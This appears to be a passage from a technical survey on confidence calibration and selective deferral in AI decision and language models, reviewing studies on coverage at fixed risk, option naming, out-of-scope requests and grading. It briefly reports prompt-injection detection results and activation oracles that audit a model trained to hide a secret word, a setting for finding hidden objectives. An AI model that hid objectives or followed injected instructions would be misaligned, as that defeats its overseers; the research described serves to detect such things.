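Jev can do less reasoning on a problem because it cannot write out intermediate steps. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested it on chains of statements such as "Bert says that Omar tells the truth, and Ben says that Bert lies". Jev's accuracy was 100% when the answer took one step, 62.5% when it took three, and no better than chance when it took six or more. The paper's own model, also called SanSi, runs the same layers up to eight times before giving its probabilities. This raised accuracy, but after about three rounds most answers stopped changing while confidence kept rising,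 so calibration stopped improving.

### How many cases a model can answer at 5% risk

Rafe and Das sent the same requests to eight decision models, including Jev, and four open language models. Each request described the options and gave them neutral names, such as "o1" and "o2", in place of their usual ones. For comparison, Rafe and Das also trained conventional classifiers on labelled examples of each task.

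The intent test, CLINC-150, contained 600 requests to a virtual assistant, each matching one of 150 intents. A separate test used 200 other requests that matched none of the intents. The workflow test had 2,000 decisions about customer service, invoices, security incidents and the activity logs of AI agents, with two to five options each. Four social-science tasks, with about 500 items each, covered personal attacks in online discussions, the power of participants, emotion and politeness.

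Jev chose the right intent for 91.3% of the 600 requests. To reduce its selective risk from 8.7% to 5%, it had to defer only the 7% of requests it was least confident about. On workflow decisions, where its accuracy was 73.2%, it could answer only 13% of cases at the same risk. The table shows several models' coverage at 5% risk, and their lower coverage when the researchers required a statistical guarantee.

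| Model | Intents, 5% risk | Intents, guaranteed | Workflows, 5% risk | Workflows, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93% | 53% | 13% | 8% |
| Kev-9B | 61% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Nimble-9B | 66% | 0% | 20% | 9% |
| this-that-model-1.0 | 78% | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, option probabilities | 86% | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemma-4-31B, option probabilities | 98% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities | 97% | 51% | 12% | 0% |

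The columns headed "5% risk" use the best threshold for the test cases, which an operator could not know in advance. When Rafe and Das chose Jev's threshold on other labelled cases, Jev still covered 93% of the intent test, with a selective risk of 4.9%. On workflow decisions, coverage was 17% and the risk was 5.8%, above the 5% target.

The results in the guaranteed columns come from a statistical procedure that gives at least 90% confidence that the risk on similar new cases is no more than 5%. Such a procedure has to leave a margin for chance. Under the guarantee, Jev answered only 317 of the 600 intent requests and got about three wrong, a risk of 0.9%. It deferred about 240 more requests than with the ordinary threshold and made about 24 fewer errors, or one fewer error for every ten extra deferrals. By Chow's rule, those deferrals would be worthwhile if an error were more than ten times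 as bad as a deferral.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many questions they can answer at a given error rate. Qwen3.6-27B was right on 73.3% of workflow decisions, almost the same as Jev. But its most confident answers were right more often than Jev's, so it could answer 42% of the decisions with a 5% error rate on those it answered, more than three times Jev's share.

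Extreme probabilities can make it hard to set a selective threshold. Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen intent a probability of at least 0.999 in 96% of cases, so almost any threshold released nearly everything. This worked at 5% risk because the model was right 94% of the time. But the guarantee required a more selective threshold, and the procedure could not find one. Gemma's stated probabilities varied more, and using them gave a guaranteed coverage of 51%.

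The answer key may explain some of the low coverage on workflow decisions. Its labels came from averaging three answers by a small language model, and a fresh answer from that model matched a key made this way only 73.5% of the time. Some of the answers counted as errors may be cases where the key was wrong or two options were defensible. To avoid these errors, a model would have to predict the key's mistakes.

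On the pooled social-science tasks, no model could answer more than about 1% of cases at 5% risk. Jev's accuracy ranged from 50.4% on emotion to 65.7% on politeness. Fitting a temperature to each task cut its pooled ECE from 0.251 to 0.038, but the ranking of cases by confidence was poor. Every decision model had an error rate of at least 20% even when it answered only the tenth of cases on which it was most confident.

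Where labelled examples exist, a conventional classifier may make deferral unnecessary. After training on CLINC-150, DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with less than half a billion parameters, answered all the intent requests with an error rate of 4.7%. The classifier would need retraining if the operator changed the list of intents, whereas Jev would only need a new request.

Deußer and colleagues ran Jev on 37 datasets covering a wider range of tasks and found its probabilities for Choice questions well calibrated. On a small set of prompt-injection attacks, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, Jev separated attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.982. Yet the usual threshold of 0.5 caught only half of the attacks. It produced no false alarms, so the operator could have lowered it.

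### Longer lists

Rafe and Das also varied the number of options while keeping the 600 intent requests the same. They started with the correct intent and four others, then added more until the list had all 150. Accuracy fell for every model in the table:

| Model | 5 options | 20 | 50 | 150 | ECE with 150 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99.0% | 97.5% | 95.7% | 91.3% | 0.032 |
| Kev-9B | 98.0% | 95.2% | 92.0% | 85.0% | 0.377 |
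| Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities | 99.5% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 94.2% | 0.022 |
| Laya (multilingual) | 94.3% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.031 |

Kev-9B remained fairly accurate with 150 options, but its probabilities became badly miscalibrated. The cause was a temperature of 2.30 that its developer had fitted on questions with fewer options. A model turns its raw scores $z_k$ into probabilities with

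$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the best option's score is 8 points above each of the others. The best option then has these probabilities:

| Number of options | $T=1$ | $T=2.30$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

With five options, the higher temperature slightly lowers the model's confidence. With 150, it gives each of the 149 other options a small extra share, and these shares add up to most of the probability. An operator who set a threshold of 0.9 after testing on short lists would defer this case even if the model were almost certain to be right. Without the stored temperature, Kev-9B's ECE with 150 options was 0.051.

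Laya failed for a different reason. It has a fixed limit on the length of the option text, and with 50 or more options its software cut off the descriptions. The multilingual version's accuracy then fell to 0.5%, but its ECE was as low as Jev's because it spread its probability so thinly that its confidence was close to its accuracy.

Rafe and Das split a long list of intents into two shorter questions, asking Jev to choose one of ten subject areas and then one of the 15 intents in that area. Overall accuracy fell to 67.3%, because Jev chose the right area only 70.3% of the time. The broad categories were harder to tell apart than the specific intents.

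### When no option fits

The probabilities of the listed options add up to one even if every option is wrong. A model asked to sort a question about the weather into "billing" or "delivery" divides all its probability between the two and may give most of it to one. That high probability means only that the option fits better than the other.

Rafe and Das measured this with the 200 requests that matched none of the 150 intents. Jev's confidence was usually lower on these than on ordinary requests, with an AUROC of 0.921 for separating the two. But with a threshold set for a 5% error rate on ordinary requests, Jev accepted 31% of the out-of-scope ones and assigned each to an intent.

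Selective risk leaves out these errors if it is measured only on requests that have a right answer. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are out of scope. At that threshold, Jev answered 92% of ordinary requests with a risk of 4.7%, so it would answer 828 of the other 900 and get about 39 wrong. It would also answer 31 of the out-of-scope requests, all wrongly. About 70 of its 859 answers would then be wrong, a risk of 8.1%.

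A stricter threshold reduces the number of out-of-scope requests a model accepts, but it also lowers coverage. With a stricter threshold, Kev-9B accepted only 1.5% of out-of-scope requests but answered only 61% of ordinary ones.

Adding an "out of scope" option worked better for Jev. It chose this option for 58.5% of the out-of-scope requests and only 0.3% of the ordinary ones. With a new threshold, it accepted 19.5% of out-of-scope requests, down from 31%, and still answered 92.5% of ordinary requests. The option helped Qwen3.6-27B even more, reducing the share of out-of-scope requests it accepted from 16.5% to 3.5%.

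Other models seldom chose the new option. Four of the open decision models chose it for at most 16.5% of out-of-scope requests. However, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev chose a similar option for 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests in their test. Rafe and Das suggest that the wording of the option and the share of out-of-scope requests may explain the difference. Operators should therefore test the option with their own model and wording.

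A case can also fit the list but lack the information needed to choose among the options. Gan and colleagues trained their models to divide probability evenly among the options when this happens, so that a low top probability would signal missing evidence. SanSi gave higher confidence to a case with the key evidence than to one without it 93.5% of the time. This could help an operator decide when to ask for more information, though the training requires examples with evidence missing.

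### What the options are called

A model may respond to an option's name more than to its description. Rafe and Das tested this with yes-or-no questions by swapping the two names and keeping the descriptions in place. For example, "yes" might originally be described as "this message needs a supervisor" and "no" as "this message does not need a supervisor". After the swap, a model that followed the descriptions would choose the same description as before, under its new name.

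On workflow questions, Jev switched to the other description 50.5% of the time. Repeating an identical request changed only 1.3% of its answers, so random variation explains very little of the switching. Its AUROC for identifying cases where the positive description applied fell from 0.89 to 0.31, well below chance. On questions about whether a discussion would turn into a personal attack, it switched 97.2% of the time.

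The swap is deliberately extreme, but a developer could create a milder version by giving an option a name that fits its description poorly. Confidence can't reliably catch the resulting errors because the names affect the probabilities. Neutral names are a simple precaution for Jev, since replacing the normal names with digits or random letters changed no more than 2.8% of its answers.

The effect varied widely between models. Kev-9B and three other open decision models switched on only 4.2% to 6.5% of the workflow questions, while Laya switched on 91.3%. Among the ordinary language models, Gemma-4-31B switched on 17.2%, and Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B switched on 40% to 49%. Decision training seems to explain part of the resistance to switching, since the language model Kev-9B was trained from switched 34 percentage points more often than Kev-9B.

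Even with neutral names, the way the software combines each name with its description can affect a model's score. One open model, this-that-model-1.0, scored 6.8 percentage points higher on the intent test when it received the descriptions without the neutral names.

The order of the options can also bias the probabilities read from a language model. To correct such biases, the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) combines temperature scaling with an adjustment for the model's prior preference among the labels. The adjustment resembles Holtzman and colleagues' correction for rare wordings. The report also tests averaging over several layouts, which requires the model to process more text.

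### What the reported confidence means

Jev returns a "confidence" as well as the option probabilities, but this number contains no additional information about whether the answer is right. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give its formula for $K$ options and a top probability of $p_{\max}$:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{K\,p_{\max}-1}{K-1}.$$

The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) found that the software for seven open models also reports a fixed rescaling of the top probability.

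Among questions with the same number of options, the rescaled number ranks answers in the same order as the top probability. But an operator who uses one threshold for questions with different numbers of options holds them to different standards. A rescaled number of 0.8 corresponds to a top probability of 0.90 with two options, 0.85 with four, and about 0.80 with 150. An operator applying Chow's rule needs the top probability itself, since that is the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

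Laya's own software returns a different "confidence", based on entropy, and gives the top probability in a separate field. With three or more options, the two measures can rank answers differently. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.52, 0.48 and 0. The first case has the higher top probability, but its entropy-based confidence is 0.14, compared with 0.37 for the second, because the second case gives one option zero probability. An operator who wants to know how likely the chosen option is to be right should therefore use the top probability for Laya too.

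A well-calibrated top probability indicates how accurate a group of decisions is likely to be, but not which of them are wrong. It can be relied on only if the group resembles the cases used to check calibration. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on short English requests, aiming for 95% accuracy among the answers it released. When they applied the same threshold in 51 other locales, mostly in other languages, Jev met the target in only eight.

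Small changes to the input can also undo a confident decision. Brom and Weigang found that one adversarial typo could change a decision to which the model had assigned a probability of 0.9999. Thresholds that met their accuracy target on clean text missed it on text with ordinary typing errors. Operators should therefore include messy examples when they choose a threshold.

A decision may even depend on what else is in the same request. Delaunay found that some open models changed their answers when they received two questions together instead of separately. These models process both questions before giving any probabilities. An operator who sets a threshold using separate questions should therefore keep sending them separately. TypeSafe says that Jev evaluates each question independently.

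### Asking the model to check its choice

An operator who doubts the option probabilities can apply P(True) to the chosen option, a method often called self-verification. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested it on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

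Phalod did not use option letters. The study scored the full text of each option, either by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities or by averaging them, and then turned the option scores into probabilities that added up to one. For self-verification, the model first chose the option with the best average score and then judged whether that option was correct. The results for Qwen-7B were:

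| Confidence score | AUROC, ARC-Challenge | Coverage at 10% error, ARC-Challenge | AUROC, TruthfulQA | Coverage at 10% error, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged likelihood | 0.555 | 0.9% | 0.593 | 0.4% |
| Self-verification | 0.886 | 46.3% | 0.667 | 0.3% |
| Summed likelihood | 0.753 | 33.4% | 0.742 | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%, but part of this gain reflects how poor averaged likelihood is as a confidence score. If all the options have the same length, averaging has the same effect as a temperature equal to the number of tokens in an option. If the better of two options leads by 4 points in summed score, its probability is 0.98 with summing. With averaging, it is 0.88 if both options have two tokens and 0.62 if both have eight. Questions with longer options therefore get lower confidence scores, even when the model is no more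 likely to be wrong.

Summed likelihood avoids this problem and needs no second call to the model. It allowed 33.4% coverage without that call, so the call added about 13 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood was clearly better than self-verification. The comparison is not exact, because summed likelihood sometimes chose a different option and so scored a different answer.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect an error in fragile reasoning but still accept a fluent false statement. This would fit the weaker results on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but the two tests differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

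The benefit also depended on the model. Self-verification clearly improved on averaged likelihood for three of the five models on ARC-Challenge, but for only one on TruthfulQA. With self-verification, TinyLlama-1.1B's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so its wrong answers usually received higher confidence scores than its right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's scores also got worse on both tests, although it is about the same size as Qwen-7B.

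A more accurate model can make the second check unnecessary. Deußer and colleagues measured Jev's accuracy on ARC-Challenge at 97.7%, so it could have answered every question and stayed within a 10% error limit. But they could not rule out that Jev had seen the test questions in training, so its accuracy on new questions of this kind may be lower.

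## The same question with and without options

Most results for multiple-choice and free-text answers come from different questions, so a difference between the results may have little to do with the format. Phalod warns that findings about confidence in multiple choice may not apply to free text, where an answer can be partly right or hard to score. A better test is to ask a model the same question twice, once with a list of answers and once without.

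### Accuracy rises to meet confidence

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) ran this test on SimpleQA with six models from 2024. Each model got each of the 4,326 questions once without options and once with four shuffled options: the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini. The table covers five of the models. Its last two columns estimate average confidence by adding ECE to accuracy.

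| Model | Accuracy, open | Accuracy, options | ECE, open | ECE, options | Estimated confidence, open | Estimated confidence, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 | 86% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 85% | 82% |

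GPT-4o's calibration error almost vanished when it was given answer options, but its confidence seems to have barely changed. Most of the improvement came from accuracy, which rose by 38 percentage points to about the level of its confidence, already near 80%. The smaller models gained about as much accuracy, but their accuracy without options was so low that they remained badly overconfident.

The confidence estimates are inferred from the other columns, assuming that a model was overconfident at every level of confidence. ECE also counts underconfidence as a positive gap, so any underconfidence would make the true average confidence lower than the estimate. Chhikara found some underconfidence at confidence levels between 20% and 40%. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so GPT-4o's average with options must still lie between 70% and 77%. Without options,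 the ECE is too large to narrow the range much.

Adding options also nearly eliminated abstention. Gemma 2 gave no real answer to 33.3% of the open questions but only 1.8% of those with options, where 53% of its replies were wrong. For GPT-4o, the share of unanswered questions fell from 7.9% to 0.02%. An operator could have deferred the questions a model declined to answer, but the options removed most of that signal. Options can also mislead a model. GPT-4o answered 137 questions correctly without options but incorrectly with them.

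### Choosing among twenty secret words

Chhikara's study measured calibration but not ranking, and ranking matters more for setting a threshold. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured both. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. In this study, the other model had learned one of 20 secret words and would give hints about it but never write it. The oracle received only that model's activations and had to name the word. Every question had one exact answer, so marking needed no human or model judge.

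With free text, the researchers sampled 20 answers and measured confidence as the share that named the most common word. With forced choice, they computed the oracle's probability for each of the 20 possible words and rescaled these to sum to one. Each row of the table is based on 6,000 cases per format.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, free text | AUROC, forced choice | ECE, free text | ECE, forced choice |
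|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 64.6% | 0.829 | 0.940 | 0.057 | 0.078 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 53.3% | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.147 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 59.0% | 0.724 | 0.922 | 0.177 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 55.0% | 0.887 | 0.959 | 0.134 | 0.131 |

Forced choice improved accuracy and ranking for all four oracles, and its AUROC was also higher than that of every other free-text score in the study. At least nine in ten of the most confident half of forced-choice answers were correct. Forced choice did not always improve calibration. Qwen3-8B had a lower ECE with free text, and so did Gemma-2-9B when the researchers used the probability of the written answer as its confidence.

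Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidate words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing. In these cases, forced choice found the right word 32% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of surface form competition, in which generic words take probability from the secret one. The oracles therefore had more information than their written answers revealed, but the auditor needed the list of 20 candidates to recover it, and would have no such list when looking for a hidden objective in a real model.

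Options can help with the confidence question too. When the oracles wrote their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the number was useless, with an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.53. When the researchers asked the same question with five permitted labels, from "very low" to "very high", and used the probability of "very high" as the score, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.81. The most likely label was almost always "very high", but its probability varied with the answer.

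### Doubt about the question and confidence in the answer

The best way to ask a model for its confidence may depend on the question format. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked five models either how uncertain they were about a question or how confident they were in their answer. For open questions, uncertainty about the question had a lower average ECE. For multiple choice, confidence in the answer did better on both ECE and AUROC. The researchers suggest that uncertainty captures the wide range of possible answers to an open question, while a short list of options lets a model rule out alternatives and judge one option more precisely.

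The difference was often small. On altered competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.521 when asked about its uncertainty and 0.526 when asked about its confidence. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, its ECE was 0.079 when asked about uncertainty and 0.103 when asked about confidence, which goes against the general pattern for listed answers. The open and multiple-choice questions came from different datasets, so subject and difficulty may explain part of the result.

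*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by removing the options from a sample of questions in a multilingual exam. It found that stated confidence was better calibrated than average token probability on the resulting open questions. For questions with options, it considers the probability of the option letter a valid measure of the model's certainty, since that one token is the whole decision.

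### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

A model that chooses the right option may still be unable to write a good answer. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on recordings that last from ten minutes to more than two hours, using 1,080 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Model judges mark the open answers against a list of criteria for each question and give partial credit.

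Huang and colleagues found that five commercial models chose the right option 68.6% of the time. When a model chose correctly, its open answer to the same question earned 53.8% of the available marks on average, compared with 34.1% when it chose wrongly. The probability that an open answer from the first group scored higher than one from the second, a measure that works like AUROC, was only 0.65. Success in multiple choice is therefore weak evidence that the same model's free-text answer is good enough to release.

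The two formats often gave opposite results. In 19% of cases the model chose the right option but wrote a clearly failing answer, and in 6% the reverse happened. Both answers passed in 21% of cases and both failed in 15%. In the rest, the open answer was middling.

One question asked when the first customer testimonial began. All five models chose 08:12 from four options, but without options their answers ranged from 01:14 to 08:44. Two models quoted the testimonial's opening words correctly and still gave the wrong time. Across all questions about when something happened, the models' average score without options was 53% of their average with options. Counting questions were hard in both formats.

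The opposite happened with a question about the main point of a recording. All five models answered it correctly in free text, but when given options, four chose a wrong answer that was more dramatic than the correct one.

### Why the comparison favours options

Options make lucky guesses possible. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and gives those answers high confidence. It has no idea about the other 60 and gives those answers low confidence. In free text it gets 40 right. With four options it also guesses 15 of the others correctly, so its accuracy rises to 55%. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.86, because the lucky guesses have the same low confidence as the errors.

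Neither change affects an operator much. At a selective risk of 5%, the model could answer about 42% of questions in free text and 43% with options, because it can answer the same 40 questions without guessing in both formats. Coverage at a fixed risk is therefore a fairer way to compare the formats than accuracy or AUROC.

Random guessing explains only part of GPT-4o's gain on SimpleQA. Its accuracy rose from 35% in free text to 73% with options, but guessing at random on every question it had failed to answer correctly in free text would have raised it only to 51%. The model must often have recognised the right answer or eliminated wrong ones. How much elimination helps depends on how plausible the wrong options are. In LongAudioSpan, GPT-5.4 got 40.9% of the multiple-choice questions right without the recordings, compared with 25% expected by chance, although the researchers had tried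 to remove questions that a model could guess from the options alone.

The options also have to include the right answer. In the SimpleQA test, someone who knew the answer put it on the list, which narrowed the possible names and dates to four. A clinic that assigns billing codes has a complete list before any letter arrives, so it can expect the full benefit of options. A person who asks who won an award in 2010 has no list to provide, and if they had to find the winner first to make one, they would no longer need to ask.

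Finally, free text is harder to mark than an option letter, so some of the apparent advantage of options may come from marking errors.

### How marking changes which score looks best

The simplest marking method, exact match, accepts an answer only if it is the same as a reference answer. Entailment accepts other wordings with the same meaning, and a model judge can follow looser instructions. Suppose the reference answer for the launch of BSkyB's digital service is "1 October 1998", and an evaluator compares two confidence scores, A and B, on four replies:

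| Reply | Score A | Score B | Exact match | Entailment in both directions | Judge that accepts the year alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1 October 1998" | 0.9 | 0.8 | right | right | right |
| "It launched on 1 October 1998" | 0.3 | 0.9 | wrong | right | right |
| "1998" | 0.8 | 0.6 | wrong | wrong | right |
| "1999" | 0.5 | 0.7 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

With exact match, score A has an AUROC of 1 and score B has 0.67. With entailment, A falls to 0.5 and B rises to 1. With the lenient judge, both have 0.67. The replies and scores are the same in all three cases, so which score is better depends entirely on how the replies are marked.

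Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found such a reversal in practice. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, answered factual questions and stated their confidence. The researchers marked the answers by exact match. They then used the average Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and mark, to choose between the raw confidence and several alternatives, including versions recalibrated on marked answers.

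On 141 test answers, the chosen alternatives looked 0.239 better than the raw confidence under exact match, but were 0.103 worse when people marked the same answers. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Recalibration therefore lowered confidence in answers that were often right.

The effect of each marking error follows from expanding the squares. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the confidences that two methods give to answer $i$, $s_i$ its mark from the grader and $y_i$ its mark from a person. If $\Delta$ is the first method's Brier score minus the second's, and $w_i$ is the weight of each answer, then

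$$\Delta_{\text{grader}}-\Delta_{\text{human}}=-2\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-b_i)(s_i-y_i).$$

For one right answer, the raw confidence was 1.00 and the recalibrated confidence was 0.72. A person marked the answer 1, which gives the recalibrated method a penalty of 0.08 and the raw method none. Exact match wrongly marked it 0, which gives the recalibrated method a penalty of 0.52 and the raw method a penalty of 1. The error moved the comparison by 0.56 in favour of the less confident method. If both methods had given the answer the same confidence, the error would not have changed the comparison.

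An operator who trusted the exact-match result would defer too much. At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen methods released 57.4 fewer right answers per 100 than raw confidence and withheld only 7.8 more wrong ones. The effect was much smaller when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on new questions. The chosen method was worse by 0.017 by human marks, a difference that could be due to chance.

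This also complicates Zong and colleagues' result for open questions, since they marked those answers by exact match. If asking about uncertainty produced lower confidence than asking about the answer, exact-match marking would have made the uncertainty question look better calibrated.

Looser marking also introduces errors. Feng and colleagues compared several graders' marks with human judgements of answers from older systems, including GPT-4 and New Bing. The table shows how much of a full mark, on average, each grader wrongly deducted from right answers or awarded to wrong ones.

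| Grader | Taken from right answers | Given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Word overlap | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Reference appears within the answer | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Model judge with reference answers | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| FactForm, a model judge with retrieved evidence | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Model judges did much better than exact match, and in the first experiment grading by any of the judges tested led to the same overall choice of confidence method as human grading. But a judge that sees only the reference answers tends to reject correct answers that the references omit. About 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in the dataset were factually right, and incomplete references were often the reason for the error. FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues propose, accepts an answer that matches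 a reference and otherwise checks it against evidence retrieved using only the question. As a result, it accepts slightly more wrong answers than the judge that sees only the references.

Two human annotators who checked the facts for themselves disagreed on 44 of 400 answers. Automatic methods can disagree far more. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, the scores from a Gemini model and from word overlap had a correlation of only 0.4, so a different grader could have led to different conclusions.

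### Errors in writing and errors in judging

Judging whether an open-ended answer is valid is a yes-or-no question. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that a pretrained model's errors in writing answers have a lower limit, which rises as the model's probabilities get worse at separating valid answers from invalid ones.

For each question $c$, let $V_c$ be the set of valid replies and $E_c$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. The proof sets up a test of judgement. Half the examples are replies drawn from the training data, which contain no errors by assumption. The other half are wrong replies picked uniformly at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge, so a reply counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/\min_c|E_c|$. If the judge mislabels a share $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ of the examples, the model's rate of wrong replies satisfies

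$$\text{err}_{\text{write}}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at that threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to replies above the threshold and the share of the training data that those replies make up. Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small, since miscalibration raises the loss, but later training can make it large. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large $\delta$.

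Take questions about birthdays. Each has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge mislabels 40% of the examples and $\delta$ is 0.02, then the model must give a wrong date at least

$$2\times 0.40-\tfrac{2}{364}-0.02\approx 77\%$$

of the time. Errors in the training data could raise this further.

For multiple choice with one right answer and $C$ options, the other terms disappear:

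$$\text{err}_{\text{write}}\;\ge\;2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt}.$$

$\text{opt}$ is the lowest judging error that any model of the same kind could reach with any threshold. If it is 20%, the model will choose wrongly at least 20% of the time with two options, 30% with four and almost 40% with 150. If $\text{opt}$ is 50%, no better than a coin toss, the minimum error is 50% with two options and 75% with four, the same as for random guessing.

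The theorem makes it reasonable to ask a model to judge answers as well as write them, but it doesn't guarantee that this will catch the errors. It only sets a minimum for how often the model writes wrong answers, based on its judging error. A model with a low judging error may still write many wrong answers, and the theorem doesn't imply that it can tell which ones they are. The judge in the proof also faces random wrong replies, while a deferral system has to judge the model's own errors, which are harder for it to spot.

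### Having the model write its own options

If a question has no answer options, an operator can have the model generate them. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sampled four answers to each question, removed duplicates, labeled the rest with letters and asked the same model to choose the best. They used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score.

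This score has two main weaknesses as a basis for deferral. When several candidates are right, they split the probability, as in the prime-number example. When all the candidates are wrong, the model still has to choose one and may do so with high confidence. Candidate order can also affect the score, but averaging over every possible order made little difference in these experiments.

Ren and colleagues added "none of the above" as an option because some lists contain no right answer. The system still released the best sampled answer, but its confidence was lower when the model gave the new option more probability. They also tried a combined method, in which the model chose an answer by letter and then judged it separately with a version of P(True). The confidence was the probability from P(True) minus the probability of "none of the above". The table gives AUROCs for PaLM 2 Large, a 2023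 Google model, on TruthfulQA and on summaries of Reddit posts.

| Confidence score | TruthfulQA | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.501 | 0.532 |
| Probability of the chosen letter | 0.532 | 0.467 |
| "None of the above" | 0.726 | 0.495 |
| P(True) | 0.738 | 0.523 |
| Combined method | 0.753 | 0.521 |

On TruthfulQA, adding "none of the above" turned a nearly useless score into a fairly good one. The probability of a letter mostly reflects how its answer compares with the other candidates, and the added option helps show whether any of them is good. P(True) without a list did slightly better. The combined method beat it by only 0.015 on 817 questions, which may be chance.

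Listing the candidates did help the model choose. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 58.3% when it chose by letter, compared with 52.8% when the system took the candidate with the highest average token probability. P(True) again did as well, at 59.1%.

None of the scores worked well for summaries. A post can have several equally good summaries, so a choice between them is uninformative. The ratings were also unreliable, because the model that rated the summaries agreed with people only 71% of the time. Rating errors push the measured AUROC towards 0.5 even if the confidence score is good.

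A model may also be overconfident in candidate answers that it wrote. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by presenting the same answer as either the model's own or the user's, and reports overconfidence when it is presented as the model's own. An operator might therefore present candidates without saying that the model wrote them.

### Confidence compared with self-generated distractors

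An operator can ask a model about each candidate answer separately, instead of having it choose from its list, and check whether the replies are consistent. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that knows nothing about a person called Kang Ji-hwan. It might give a 60% chance that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that he was born in 1990. These estimates can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose that mentioning a claim is enough to make a model more willing to accept it, especially when the model knows little about the subject.

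Their method, DINCO, has the model write alternatives to its answer, called distractors, and state its confidence in each one in a separate prompt. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. If $f(c_0)$ is the confidence in the original answer and $f(c)$ the confidence in a distractor $c$, the corrected score is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c} f(c)\,u(c)\,k(c)\bigr)}.$$

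The raw confidences for the two birth years add up to 1.2, so dividing each by the total gives 0.5. A third year with the same raw confidence would reduce all three to 0.33.

The weights $u$ and $k$, which come from a small entailment model, prevent the method from counting one answer several times. The weight $u$ is low for a distractor that means the same as another, and $k$ is low for one that doesn't contradict the original answer. Without them, "It's Canberra" would count as a rival to "Canberra". If the model gave each of three such wordings a confidence of 0.9, the score of a right answer would fall to 0.33. In a test with Qwen3-8B, removing the weights raised the ECE of the corrected score from 0.171 to 0.358.

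Each candidate also needs a separate prompt. If a model sees all the candidates together, it can use simple arithmetic to make its numbers add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency.

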